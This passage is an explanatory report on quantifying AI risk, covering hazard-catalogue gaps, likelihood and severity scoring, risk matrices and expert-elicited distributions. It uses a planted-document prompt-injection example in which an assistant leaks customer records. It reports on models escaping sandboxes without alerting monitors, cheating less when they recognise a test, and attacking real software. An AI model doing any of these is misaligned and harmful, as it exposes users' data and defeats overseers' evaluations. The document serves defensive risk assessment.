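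The final score is a lower bound only if the scores for individual scenarios are right. A team that follows the workbook's rule of recording its highest remaining estimate may overstate the risk from the scenarios it found by more than the risk it omitted by missing others. The final score could therefore be too high or too low.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that such estimates are still useful for identifying the main routes to harm and comparing safeguards. They are less suitable for showing that a system is safe enough, which requires an upper bound on the risk. The company could use its scenarios to decide whether to improve the mail filter or withdraw a permission, but not to promise customers that the chance of a leak is below 1%. Jackson and colleagues also find no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Even in cybersecurity, which has well-established catalogues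 of attacks, coverage remains partial.

Two assessors can roughly estimate how many scenarios they have missed by using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. The assessors search separately and compare their lists. If the first finds 12 scenarios and the second finds 10, with 6 in common, then the second found half of the first's scenarios. This suggests that the second's 10 are about half of all the scenarios there are to find, so the total is about 20. Together the assessors have found 16, which leaves about 4 missing. The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent. If both assessors work from the same catalogue, they will tend to find and miss the same scenarios, and the estimate will be too low.

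### Whether people notice what is missing

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment on this problem that they first published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would account for. One group of 93 saw the full tree, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a last one for "all other problems". Two smaller groups each saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover all possibilities.

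Students given the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief combined, and 7.8% to "all other problems". When those three branches were missing, students who noticed the gap should have moved the 39% to "all other problems", raising its share to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

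| Group that saw a pruned tree | Missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the pruned tree | Correct share for "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but by their own figures the mechanics did a little better than that. With the same three branches missing, the students moved about 16% of the missing share to "other" and the mechanics about 41%. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports the same pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did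 not adjust enough. Expertise seems to help, but a team of experts cannot assume that it would notice a gap.

In a follow-up study by Slovic and colleagues, people who saw a pruned tree also thought that a starting failure of any kind was less likely. This is more worrying for risk assessment because, if people assessing AI systems react in the same way, a short list of hazards will make the whole system look safer.

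*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible explanations: people may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the tree too much. It identified failure to think of causes as a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and found that uncertainty about the branches can add to it.

A long catalogue should help if assessors miss causes mainly because they don't think of them. But the catalogue has gaps too, and assessors who have worked through 61 aspects may be too confident that nothing is left. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that predefined categories and examples can narrow what assessors consider. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category for "other" scenarios, but it is hard to use well. Assessors who fill it in by intuition are making the same judgement that the students and mechanics made badly.

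How a catalogue divides its subject can also affect how important each part seems. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012, reprint) report in *Fault Trees* that people judged a branch more important when they saw it split into two. The workbook divides capabilities into 32 aspects and affordances into six, so it may lead assessors to overrate the importance of capabilities, although the experiments were about cars and cannot show whether it does.

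PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* claims that the catalogue ensures "more comprehensive hazard discovery". The car experiments make this plausible but did not test it, since participants divided up failures and did not have to think of hazards themselves. Wisakanto and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the design and report favourable comments from expert reviewers, but leave studies of hazard coverage to future work.

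A direct test would be to give two groups of assessors the same description of the assistant and the same number of hours. One group would use the workbook and the other would start from a blank page. People who don't know which group wrote which scenarios would then merge the duplicates and count the serious ones. The count of scenarios that only the blank-page group found would be the most informative, because those scenarios would show what the catalogue leads people to overlook.

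The company can get some of the benefit of both approaches by having each assessor write a list before opening the workbook. As a last check, it could use Slovic and colleagues' list of things experts often overlook, which includes human error, slow cumulative effects, single causes that disable several safeguards at once, and people's reactions to the safeguards themselves. In their example of the last, dams and levees make floods rarer, but people feel safe and build on the flood plain, and the average yearly loss rises. Similarly, the company's employees might stop reading the assistant's outgoing messages because they trust the filter.

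## Scoring scenarios in bands of likelihood and severity

After writing out the planted-document scenario step by step, the assessors score it in the PRA for AI workbook. They choose a harm severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8, and the workbook looks up the pair's risk level, from 0 to 9.

### Severity levels

Wisakanto and colleagues define each severity level by several kinds of harm, so an assessor can use whichever fits the scenario. The table gives the minimum figures for each level.

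| Severity level | Deaths | Damage | Out of work for a year or more | Comparable event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion (probably a misprint) | 12 million | The Iraq War |
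| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 (probably a misprint) | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn enough to live | A third world war |

The full version also covers politics, the economy, the environment and social order. For example, the destruction of 1,000 acres of old-growth forest is level 1, and a major oil spill in a sensitive sea is level 2.

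At levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, the damage figure is $10 million per death. The same rate would put level 4 at $400 billion, so the printed $40 billion is probably missing a zero. The figure of 15,000 unemployed at level 5 must also be wrong, since level 4 requires 12 million. A team that scores a loss between $40 billion and $400 billion should record which level 4 figure it used.

The limits for deaths come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding the results (21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on). The bands therefore get wider as the harm grows, with the upper limit 20 times the lower limit at level 1 and about 140 times at level 5. Wisakanto and colleagues wanted the scale to reflect how harm from AI can cascade through society, and they picked the starting number to give practical limits. The spacing is a design choice and isn't based on accident data.

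The earlier £2 million leak was too small for this scale. Suppose the assistant can in fact open 50,000 customers' records, and each leaked record would cost the company $200. The loss would then be $10 million, which only just reaches level 1.

### Likelihood levels

The likelihood levels stand for odds over the period of the assessment, which here is one year.

| Likelihood level | Odds | Example |
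|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 or better | Rolling a six |
| 7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | A professional basketball player making 14 free throws in a row |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Seven heads in a row |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A natural pregnancy resulting in triplets |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A random person being albino |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | A royal flush on the first deal |
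| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Twenty heads in a row |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | A dinosaur-killing asteroid hitting Earth in a given year |
| 0 | Below 1 in 1 trillion | A perpetual motion machine |

No level covers odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 trillion. This gap rarely matters, because hardly anyone could defend an estimate that small.

The coin, dice and card examples matter because they give assessors a feel for odds that few people can picture, but the published table puts four of the seven in the wrong band. It lists seven heads in a row at level 7, but the odds are 1 in 128, so it appears at level 6 here. It lists three double sixes in a row at level 6, but the odds are 1 in 46,656, which is level 4. It also reverses the levels of two poker hands, putting a straight flush (about 1 in 70,000) at level 5 and four of a kind (about 1 in 4,200) at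 level 4. An assessor who judges a scenario to be about as likely as three double sixes would choose a level two steps too high. It is safer to work from the odds and ignore the examples.

### Multiplying the steps

The chance of one in 200 used so far was a first guess. Suppose the team has since checked the mail logs and run some tests, and now has these estimates:

| Step | Chance | What the chance takes for granted |
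|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants a document within the year | 0.3 | Nothing |
| The assistant retrieves it and follows the instructions | 0.2 | Someone has planted a document |
| The outgoing checks miss the email | 0.1 | The assistant has followed the instructions |

The chance of a leak is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or about 1 in 167, which is likelihood level 6. The loss is severity level 1. The workbook's table maps this pair to risk level 3.

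| Likelihood level | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Severity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

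In the rows for likelihood levels 6 and 7, the risk level is the likelihood level plus the severity level, minus four. Adding makes sense because each step in likelihood represents a factor of ten, and adding steps on such a scale amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. The table departs from this rule for rare catastrophes, giving a globally catastrophic outcome at likelihood level 1 a risk level of 6 instead of 3.

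The multiplication is correct only if each later chance is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier steps have already happened. In symbols:

P(leak) = P(planted) × P(followed | planted) × P(missed | planted and followed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Wisakanto and colleagues use the same form for misuse in general, multiplying the chance that a capability exists by the chance that someone misuses it if it exists and by the chance of harm if someone does.

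The last factor is easy to get wrong. The company may know that its filter misses 10% of the emails in which employees attach customer records by mistake. But an attacker who can make the assistant send an email can also make it disguise the records, for example by encoding them. If the filter misses half of the disguised emails, the chance of a leak is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, and the risk level rises from 3 to 4.

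Published test results can also depend on conditions that are easy to miss. For *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), researchers told models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, while earlier models had stayed below 15%. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in only 0.36 × 0.45 = 16% of its runs there. An assessor could use either figure, but using 45% would require a separate step for the chance that the model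 agrees to try.

Assessors also have to count the attacker's attempts. The 0.006 figure assumes an attacker sends one document. If the attacker sends ten, and each independently has a 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% chance of causing a leak, the chance that at least one works is about 18%. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 5.5% for the year, or likelihood level 7.

The team should record each step's probability as a number and choose a band only for the result. If it recorded only bands, all three steps in the example would be at likelihood level 8, which runs from 10% to 100%. The product of the three probabilities could be anything from one in 1,000 to certainty.

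### Scenarios with more than one outcome

A leak could cost far more than $10 million, for instance if a court allowed every customer to sue. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors enter several pairs of likelihood and severity levels for one scenario, and each likelihood must be the chance of the severity it is paired with. If one leak in five would cost over $200 million, the chance of that outcome is 0.006 × 0.2 = 0.0012. That is still likelihood level 6, but the severity is now level 2, so the pair scores 4. An assessor who recorded only the typical loss would have reported a score of 3.

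The opposite mistake is to combine the worst severity with the likelihood of any leak. If only one leak in 20 cost that much, the chance would be 0.0003, or likelihood level 5, and the correct score would be 3. Combining severity level 2 with the 0.006 chance of any leak would give 4. The workbook's instructions for interactions between aspects can lead to this error, because assessors following them record the highest severity and the highest likelihood for each scenario. It is safer to use the highest-scoring pair in which the likelihood is the chance of that severity.

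### From a test result to an estimate

Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, that gets past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts. Getting past the filter is only one step in the scenario, so the assessor compares the test conditions with those of the scenario and records the result as partial evidence for that step, rather than entering 30% as the chance of harm. They then combine it with the estimates for the other steps.

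Suppose the company's own red team gets disguised records past the mail filter 30% of the time. Using that rate unadjusted gives 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.018, or likelihood level 7. But the testers had read the filter's rules. If an outsider who hadn't read them would succeed only 10% of the time, the estimate goes back to 0.006 and level 6. On the other hand, the planted document could tell the assistant to send the records five times, each in a different disguise. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one would get through 83% of the time, and the yearly chance of a leak would be 5%.

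The same test result can therefore support estimates that differ by a factor of eight. The assessor has to decide which attacker the scenario is about and write that down. A second test could narrow the range by using testers who haven't seen the rules and counting how many tries they need.

Tests in which nothing goes wrong are harder to use. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that failing to demonstrate a capability does not prove it is absent, and that testers usually fail to bring out everything a system can do. They accept "arguments from inability", which assign a low likelihood because the system lacks something the scenario requires. Such an argument is strong for scenarios that depend on the assistant emailing outsiders if the company has withdrawn its permission to do so. It is much weaker if the assistant has only ignored the tricks in 50 test documents, because the 51st may use a better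 one.

### Models that suspect a test

A test result is also less informative if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour when someone is monitoring them.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the size of such an effect. The experiment placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

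If the effect is real, a test the model recognises could give a failure rate five times too low. That would shift the score by at most one likelihood level, so the bands partly absorb the error, but nobody knows how large the effect is in other settings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the audit gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Assessors therefore have little or no basis for correcting the failure rate.

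Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examines an AISI test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software. When they replayed the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A failed test should therefore raise the likelihood estimate by the usual amount, while a clean result from a model that may have recognised the test should lower it by less than usual.

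The problem is probably smaller for the planted document than for deliberate misconduct, because an assistant that mistakes a stranger's text for an order isn't choosing to misbehave. The assistant might still be more suspicious of documents in an obvious test. The company could mix its test documents into ordinary work, with realistic senders and subjects, and compare the results with its logs from normal use.

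### What the highest level leaves out

The report card shows only the highest risk level in each aspect group and the highest overall. Suppose the company finds ten independent ways for records to leak, each with a 0.6% chance a year and a loss of $10 million. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.994¹⁰, or 5.8%. A single scenario with that chance and the same loss would be at likelihood level 7 and score 4. The report card shows 3, the same score as if the company had found only one of the ten.

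If the ten scenarios all depend on the same mail filter, they are not independent, and the combined chance is probably lower. It must be between 0.6%, the chance of each scenario, and 6%, the sum of all ten chances.

The earlier warning about splitting scenarios also applies here, because splitting can lower the score. A scenario with a probability of 0.012 is at likelihood level 7 and scores 4, but if it is split into two scenarios with a probability of 0.006 each, each scores only 3. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guide for military projects, calls this "accident splitting". It also warns that people who know the scoring table may, consciously or not, choose estimates that attract less attention from managers. A team can guard against this bias by agreeing on a probability before anyone looks up the level.

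Wisakanto and colleagues report the maximum so that averaging doesn't dilute the most serious findings. This is a convincing argument against averaging, since one scenario at level 7 and nine at level 0 have an average of 0.7, which would hide the serious one. Another alternative is to combine the probabilities, which is necessary to find the chance of at least one leak. Neither the maximum nor an average does this.

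A better argument for the maximum is that duplicate entries don't change it. The catalogue's categories overlap, so the entry log may contain the planted document three times. Adding those entries would give 0.018 and a false level 4, while the maximum would stay at 3. A team that wants a total must first merge the duplicates and then work out which scenarios share a cause.

The workbook's tallied risk matrix shows how many scenarios fall into each combination of likelihood and severity. If one cell holds ten entries, a reader should be suspicious of the single 3 on the report card. The output log records the reasoning behind each entry. Wisakanto and colleagues tell readers to use the report card together with the matrix and the log.

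### The case against risk matrices

The workbook's table is a risk matrix, a grid that gives a rating for each combination of likelihood and severity categories. Companies and governments have used such grids for decades. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) describes a widespread belief that the ratings reflect an underlying numerical ranking. Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) is the best-known criticism of that belief.

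Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. The Ministry of Defence makes the same point about grids on which both scales rise in steps of ten, so that the risk within a single cell varies by a factor of 100. The workbook's cells each cover an even wider range because its severity bands are wider. At likelihood level 6 and severity level 1, the average yearly loss can be from $10,000 (one chance in 1,000 of losing $10 million) to almost $2 million (nearly one in 100 of losing nearly $200 million).

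A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. In the workbook, a 0.9% chance of losing $190 million scores 3, and a 1.1% chance of losing $11 million scores 4. The average loss is $1.7 million for the first risk and $121,000 for the second, so the risk with the higher score is about 14 times smaller.

According to Cox, risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when the more likely risks tend to be the less severe ones. For example, a matrix might split likelihood at 50% and severity at $50 million, and rate a risk "low" if both are below the line, "medium" if only one is above, and "high" if both are. A 10% chance of losing $65 million and a 65% chance of losing $10 million are then both medium, and each has an average loss of $6.5 million. A 35% chance of losing $40 million is low, but its average loss is $14 million. A team that dealt with the medium risks first would do worse than one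 that chose at random. The more likely AI risks may well be the less severe ones too, since small leaks are presumably more common than catastrophes.

Cox also objects that scoring in bands can misdirect spending on safeguards. Suppose one change to the mail filter would cut the chance of a leak from 0.9% to 0.11%, and another would cut the chance of a different leak from 1.1% to 0.9%. The first removes almost 90% of the risk but leaves the level at 3, while the second removes less than 20% but lowers the level from 4 to 3. A manager who paid for lower scores would therefore fund the second change, even though the first reduces risk more.

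Cox also argued that nobody can assign a severity category objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that two users may rate the same risks in opposite ways. A later section discusses whether users of the workbook agree with each other.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, extended the list to 24 problems and recommended replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. One problem is doing arithmetic on ordinal scales, which rank risks without measuring the distances between them. Risk level 6 is worse than risk level 3, but it isn't twice as bad, and an average of the two is meaningless. Standards Malaysia's *MS IEC/ISO 31010:2011*, the Malaysian edition of an international standard that has since been revised, also states that applying mathematical formulas to ordinal scores is strictly invalid. A paper summarised by the Society of Petroleum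 Engineers (SPE) is less critical than Krisper's and describes some of the flaws as correctable.

The workbook avoids several of these faults. Its levels have numerical limits, its grid has 54 cells where many matrices have 25 or fewer, and its scores come from a lookup table instead of from multiplying ranks. But range compression and wrong orderings come from using bands at all, so adding cells only makes them less frequent. Cox also complained that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions, and Wisakanto and colleagues report no such test of theirs.

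Wisakanto and colleagues use bands anyway, to avoid false precision. Bands also spare assessors from working out an error range for every estimate, as the methods in the next section require. The loss of detail is acceptable when a team has a week to score dozens of scenarios. But Wisakanto and colleagues criticize AI developers' safety policies for a similar practice, reducing complex risks to coarse categories. Their workbook differs in that it keeps the reasoning next to the score, so a reader can recover the detail that the band leaves out.

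### When the levels are good enough

The Ministry of Defence recommends using matrices to sort risks roughly at an early stage, and later to decide how senior a manager must be to approve each one. It advises against using them to check whether a system meets a numerical safety target, or as the only method for complex or very harmful risks. Standards Malaysia gives similar advice on risk scores in general, treating them as a way to find the risks that need closer study.

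Only large differences in level are reliable for sorting risks. Under the workbook's limits, with the world's population of about 8 billion as the ceiling for severity level 6, a risk that scores at least four levels above another always has the higher expected number of deaths. A difference of three is usually not enough to guarantee this. For example, an 11% chance of 800 deaths scores 7 and a one in 11,000 chance of 3 million deaths scores 4, but the expected tolls are 88 and about 270. These guarantees cover only errors due to the bands, not errors in the estimates themselves.

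It also helps to check how close an estimate is to the edge of its band. The planted document scenario is estimated at 0.006, in a band that runs from 0.001 to 0.01, so an increase of two thirds would move it up a likelihood level. If the chance that someone plants a document is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the result is 0.012 and the risk level is 4. The company should therefore treat the scenario as a 3 that could easily be a 4, and spend its next hour on the mail logs, which are the most direct evidence of that chance.

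Wisakanto and colleagues hope that the levels will also make different AI systems comparable. The Ministry of Defence doubts that a shared matrix achieves this by itself, because systems differ in how many people they expose, how much they are used and how many accidents are possible. Two assistants may both score 3 even though one has a single route to a leak and the other has ten. Comparing versions of the same assistant is more reliable, provided the team uses the same period, scope and way of dividing scenarios.

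Assessors need the probabilities for decisions that depend on a total. If the company requires the chance of any leak to stay below 1% a year, a report card with nothing above 3 doesn't show that the assistant passes. The assessors would have to go back to the entry log, merge the duplicates and combine the chances. The ten independent scenarios give a combined chance of 5.8%, so the assistant would fail.

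## Estimating with probability distributions

The assessors put the yearly chance of a leak at 0.006 by multiplying three single numbers, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but they were not equally sure of all three. The workbook's likelihood band allows for some error, but it has the same width whether they tested a step a thousand times or guessed its probability. If they give each step a probability distribution instead, they can state how unsure they are of each step and calculate the resulting uncertainty in the yearly chance.

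SaferAI has the most developed method of this kind for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides it into six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cybercrime.

### SaferAI's six steps

| Step | What the analysts do | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
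| 1. Choose scenarios | Combine types of attacker, target and attack, and keep a few representative cases | An outsider uses a planted document to get customer records |
| 2. Build the model | Split each scenario into quantities that people can estimate | The three steps, and the cost of a leak |
| 3. Set a baseline | Estimate those quantities for a world without AI | The chance that an employee doing the same job sends the records to an impostor |
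| 4. Pick key risk indicators | Choose measurable quantities that signal a change in the risk | The share of planted test documents that the assistant obeys |
| 5. Estimate the uplift | Ask experts how each quantity would change with the indicator | The chance that it obeys a real document, at several test scores |
| 6. Simulate | Fit distributions to the answers and combine them | A range for the chance of a leak and for the average yearly loss |

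For misuse by criminals, the model in step 2 has four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying them gives the expected yearly damage. For example, using invented numbers, 100 attackers making five attempts each, with a 2% chance of success and $200,000 in damage per success, would cause $2 million in expected damage a year. AI might raise any of the four quantities, and modest increases compound. If each rose by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high. This approach predates AI risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar breakdown in FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which they consider the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk.

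Analysts can split the chance of success into smaller steps, as the company did. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests. But Murray and colleagues warn that experts may picture a different route at each step, so that the combined figure describes no attack that could happen. Murray's team stops splitting a step when good data exist for the whole step.

The baseline in step 3 comes from crime statistics, case histories and review by a specialist. To check whether the review works, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is weak evidence, because there was only one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false. One objection was also mild. The researchers had raised a probability from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer thought the figures were "probably a little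 high".

Steps 4 and 5 are the most original part of the method. A key risk indicator is usually a score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks. The researchers prefer benchmarks to red-team exercises because benchmarks are cheap to repeat on every new model. They then choose about five tasks of increasing difficulty and ask experts what the number of attackers or the chance of success would be if each task were the hardest that an AI model could reliably solve.

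The answers form a curve that analysts can reuse without interviewing the experts again. Suppose the company's experts estimate a 0.1 chance that the assistant would obey a real planted document if it obeyed 5% of the test documents, and a 0.3 chance if it obeyed 20%. When the supplier releases a version that obeys 10%, analysts can draw a straight line between those two points and estimate a chance of about 0.17.

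Specialists in other fields have answered questions of this type. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% when experts were asked to assume that AI had reached certain benchmark scores, such as matching expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test.

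### The IDEA protocol

For expert elicitation, SaferAI uses a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first studies the material, makes estimates alone, and writes down the reasons for them. The group then discusses the largest disagreements. Afterwards, each expert makes a second estimate in private, with no obligation to agree with the group or change the first one. The analysts then combine these second estimates.

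For every quantity, the experts answer four questions in a fixed order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The format guards against overconfidence, since people who start from a best guess tend to set too narrow a range around it. The fourth answer lets analysts rescale everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 0.1, a highest of 0.4 and a best guess of 0.2 for the chance that the assistant obeys a planted document, with 70% confidence in the range. Its bounds are a factor of two from the best guess. For 90% confidence, they have to be a factor of about three from it, at 0.067 and 0.6, assuming the bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale that the calculation below uses.

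The workbook records the team's highest remaining estimate, whereas SaferAI keeps every expert's distribution and weights them all equally. Adding experts therefore does not in itself raise SaferAI's result.

The procedure is slow. For one ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues needed estimates of ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 sets of answers per round. They skipped quantities that were already at 85% or more without AI, because AI could add little to them. Even so, one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the subject.

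### Fitting and simulating

The next task is to turn each expert's answers into a curve. For probabilities, SaferAI uses the Beta distribution, which covers only values from 0 to 1 and can lean to either side. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape:

density at p ∝ p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1)

The peak is at (α−1)/(α+β−2) and the mean at α/(α+β). A computer tries different values of α and β until the curve fits the expert's best guess and range as closely as possible. For the expert above, α = 2 and β = 5 fit well, with the peak at exactly 0.2 and a 90% range of 0.063 to 0.58.

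Amounts of money and numbers of attackers can exceed 1, so Murray and colleagues model them with the PERT distribution, a stretched version of the beta distribution. It has a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*, and its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. If a leak could cost between $2 million and $60 million and would most likely cost $10 million, the mean is $17 million. The fixed maximum is a weakness because the distribution gives any loss above it zero probability. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates risks with rare, enormous losses, and they advise modelling those risks separately.

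A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the curves. The computer draws one random value from each curve, multiplies the values and records the result, repeating this 10,000 times. The average of the results estimates the mean, and the middle 9,000 give the 90% range.

### The planted document with ranges

Suppose the company's experts have settled on these 90% ranges:

| Step | Middle estimate | 90% range | Factor either way |
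|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants a document within the year | 0.3 | 0.15–0.6 | 2 |
| The assistant retrieves it and follows the instructions | 0.2 | 0.067–0.6 | 3 |
| The outgoing checks miss the email | 0.1 | 0.033–0.3 | 3 |

Ranges that go the same factor up and down suit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This makes a simulation unnecessary. Multiplying quantities means adding their logarithms, and if the errors are independent, the spreads combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

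√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 3)²) = √(0.48 + 1.21 + 1.21) ≈ 1.70

Since e^1.70 is about 5.5, the 90% range for the product is 0.0011 to 0.033, a factor of 5.5 on either side of the median of 0.006. This range is narrower than the one obtained by multiplying the three low ends together and the three high ends together, because the experts are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction on all three steps.

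The mean is higher than the median because the distribution extends further above the median than below it. If the true chance is five times the median of 0.006, it is larger by 0.024, but if it is a fifth of the median, it is smaller by only 0.005. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the median on the log scale. That distance is 1.70 here, so σ is 1.70/1.645, or 1.03, and the mean is 0.006 × 1.7, or about 0.010.

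The expected loss depends on the mean. At $10 million a leak, it is $60,000 a year with single numbers and about $100,000 with distributions, even though the best guesses are the same. The 90% range for this average is $11,000 to $330,000. In any particular year the company will lose either nothing or about $10 million, so the range doesn't describe a single year's loss. Murray and colleagues make the same distinction, and their ranges show how unsure the experts are about an average, not how much results vary around it.

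The ranges also show where more evidence would help most. The previous section suggested spending the next hour on the mail logs, which bear on the first step, but testing the assistant to learn more about the second step is a better use of the time. Even if the company knew the first chance exactly, the range for the product would still be a factor of 4.7 either way. Narrowing the second step's range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5 would reduce that to a factor of 3.9, even with the first chance still uncertain.

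How a best guess is interpreted can affect the result as much as the evidence. The calculation treats each best guess as a median, with the truth equally likely to be above or below it. SaferAI treats it as the most likely value, because research on elicitation suggests that this is what people tend to report. Beta distributions with peaks at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and similar ranges have means of about 0.33, 0.29 and 0.17. The product of these means is 0.016, which raises the expected loss to about $160,000. A company should ask its experts whether their best guesses are medians or most likely values.

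### When errors move together

The independence assumption is doubtful here. If attackers are more skilled than the experts think, all three chances are probably too low, since skilled attackers would plant more documents, write more convincing ones and disguise the records better. In the extreme case, where all the errors move together, the factors multiply to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, and the range runs from 0.0003 (0.006/18) to 0.11 (0.006 × 18).

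| Assumption | Mean chance of a leak | 90% range | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three single numbers | 0.006 | None | $60,000 |
| Independent errors | 0.010 | 0.0011–0.033 | $100,000 |
| Errors that move together | 0.026 | 0.0003–0.11 | $260,000 |

(The mean in the last row takes into account that no step can have a chance above 1.)

The truth is probably between the last two rows. An assessor who reports only the independent case gives a range that looks careful but may be much too narrow.

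SaferAI's simulation deals with part of this problem by drawing all the values in a round from the same expert. Suppose an optimist gives the low end of every range and a pessimist the high end. Their separate results are 0.0003 and 0.108, which average 0.054. If the analysts averaged the two experts' answers at each step and then multiplied, they would get only 0.021, because the pessimist's high answers would no longer be multiplied together.

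The simulation still draws each quantity separately within one expert's answers. Murray and colleagues also leave out the connection between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people. They point to a larger source of shared error, which is that testers may fail to bring out what an AI model can do. Every estimate based on its test scores would then be too low, and adding more scenarios would not help.

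### What the cyber study found

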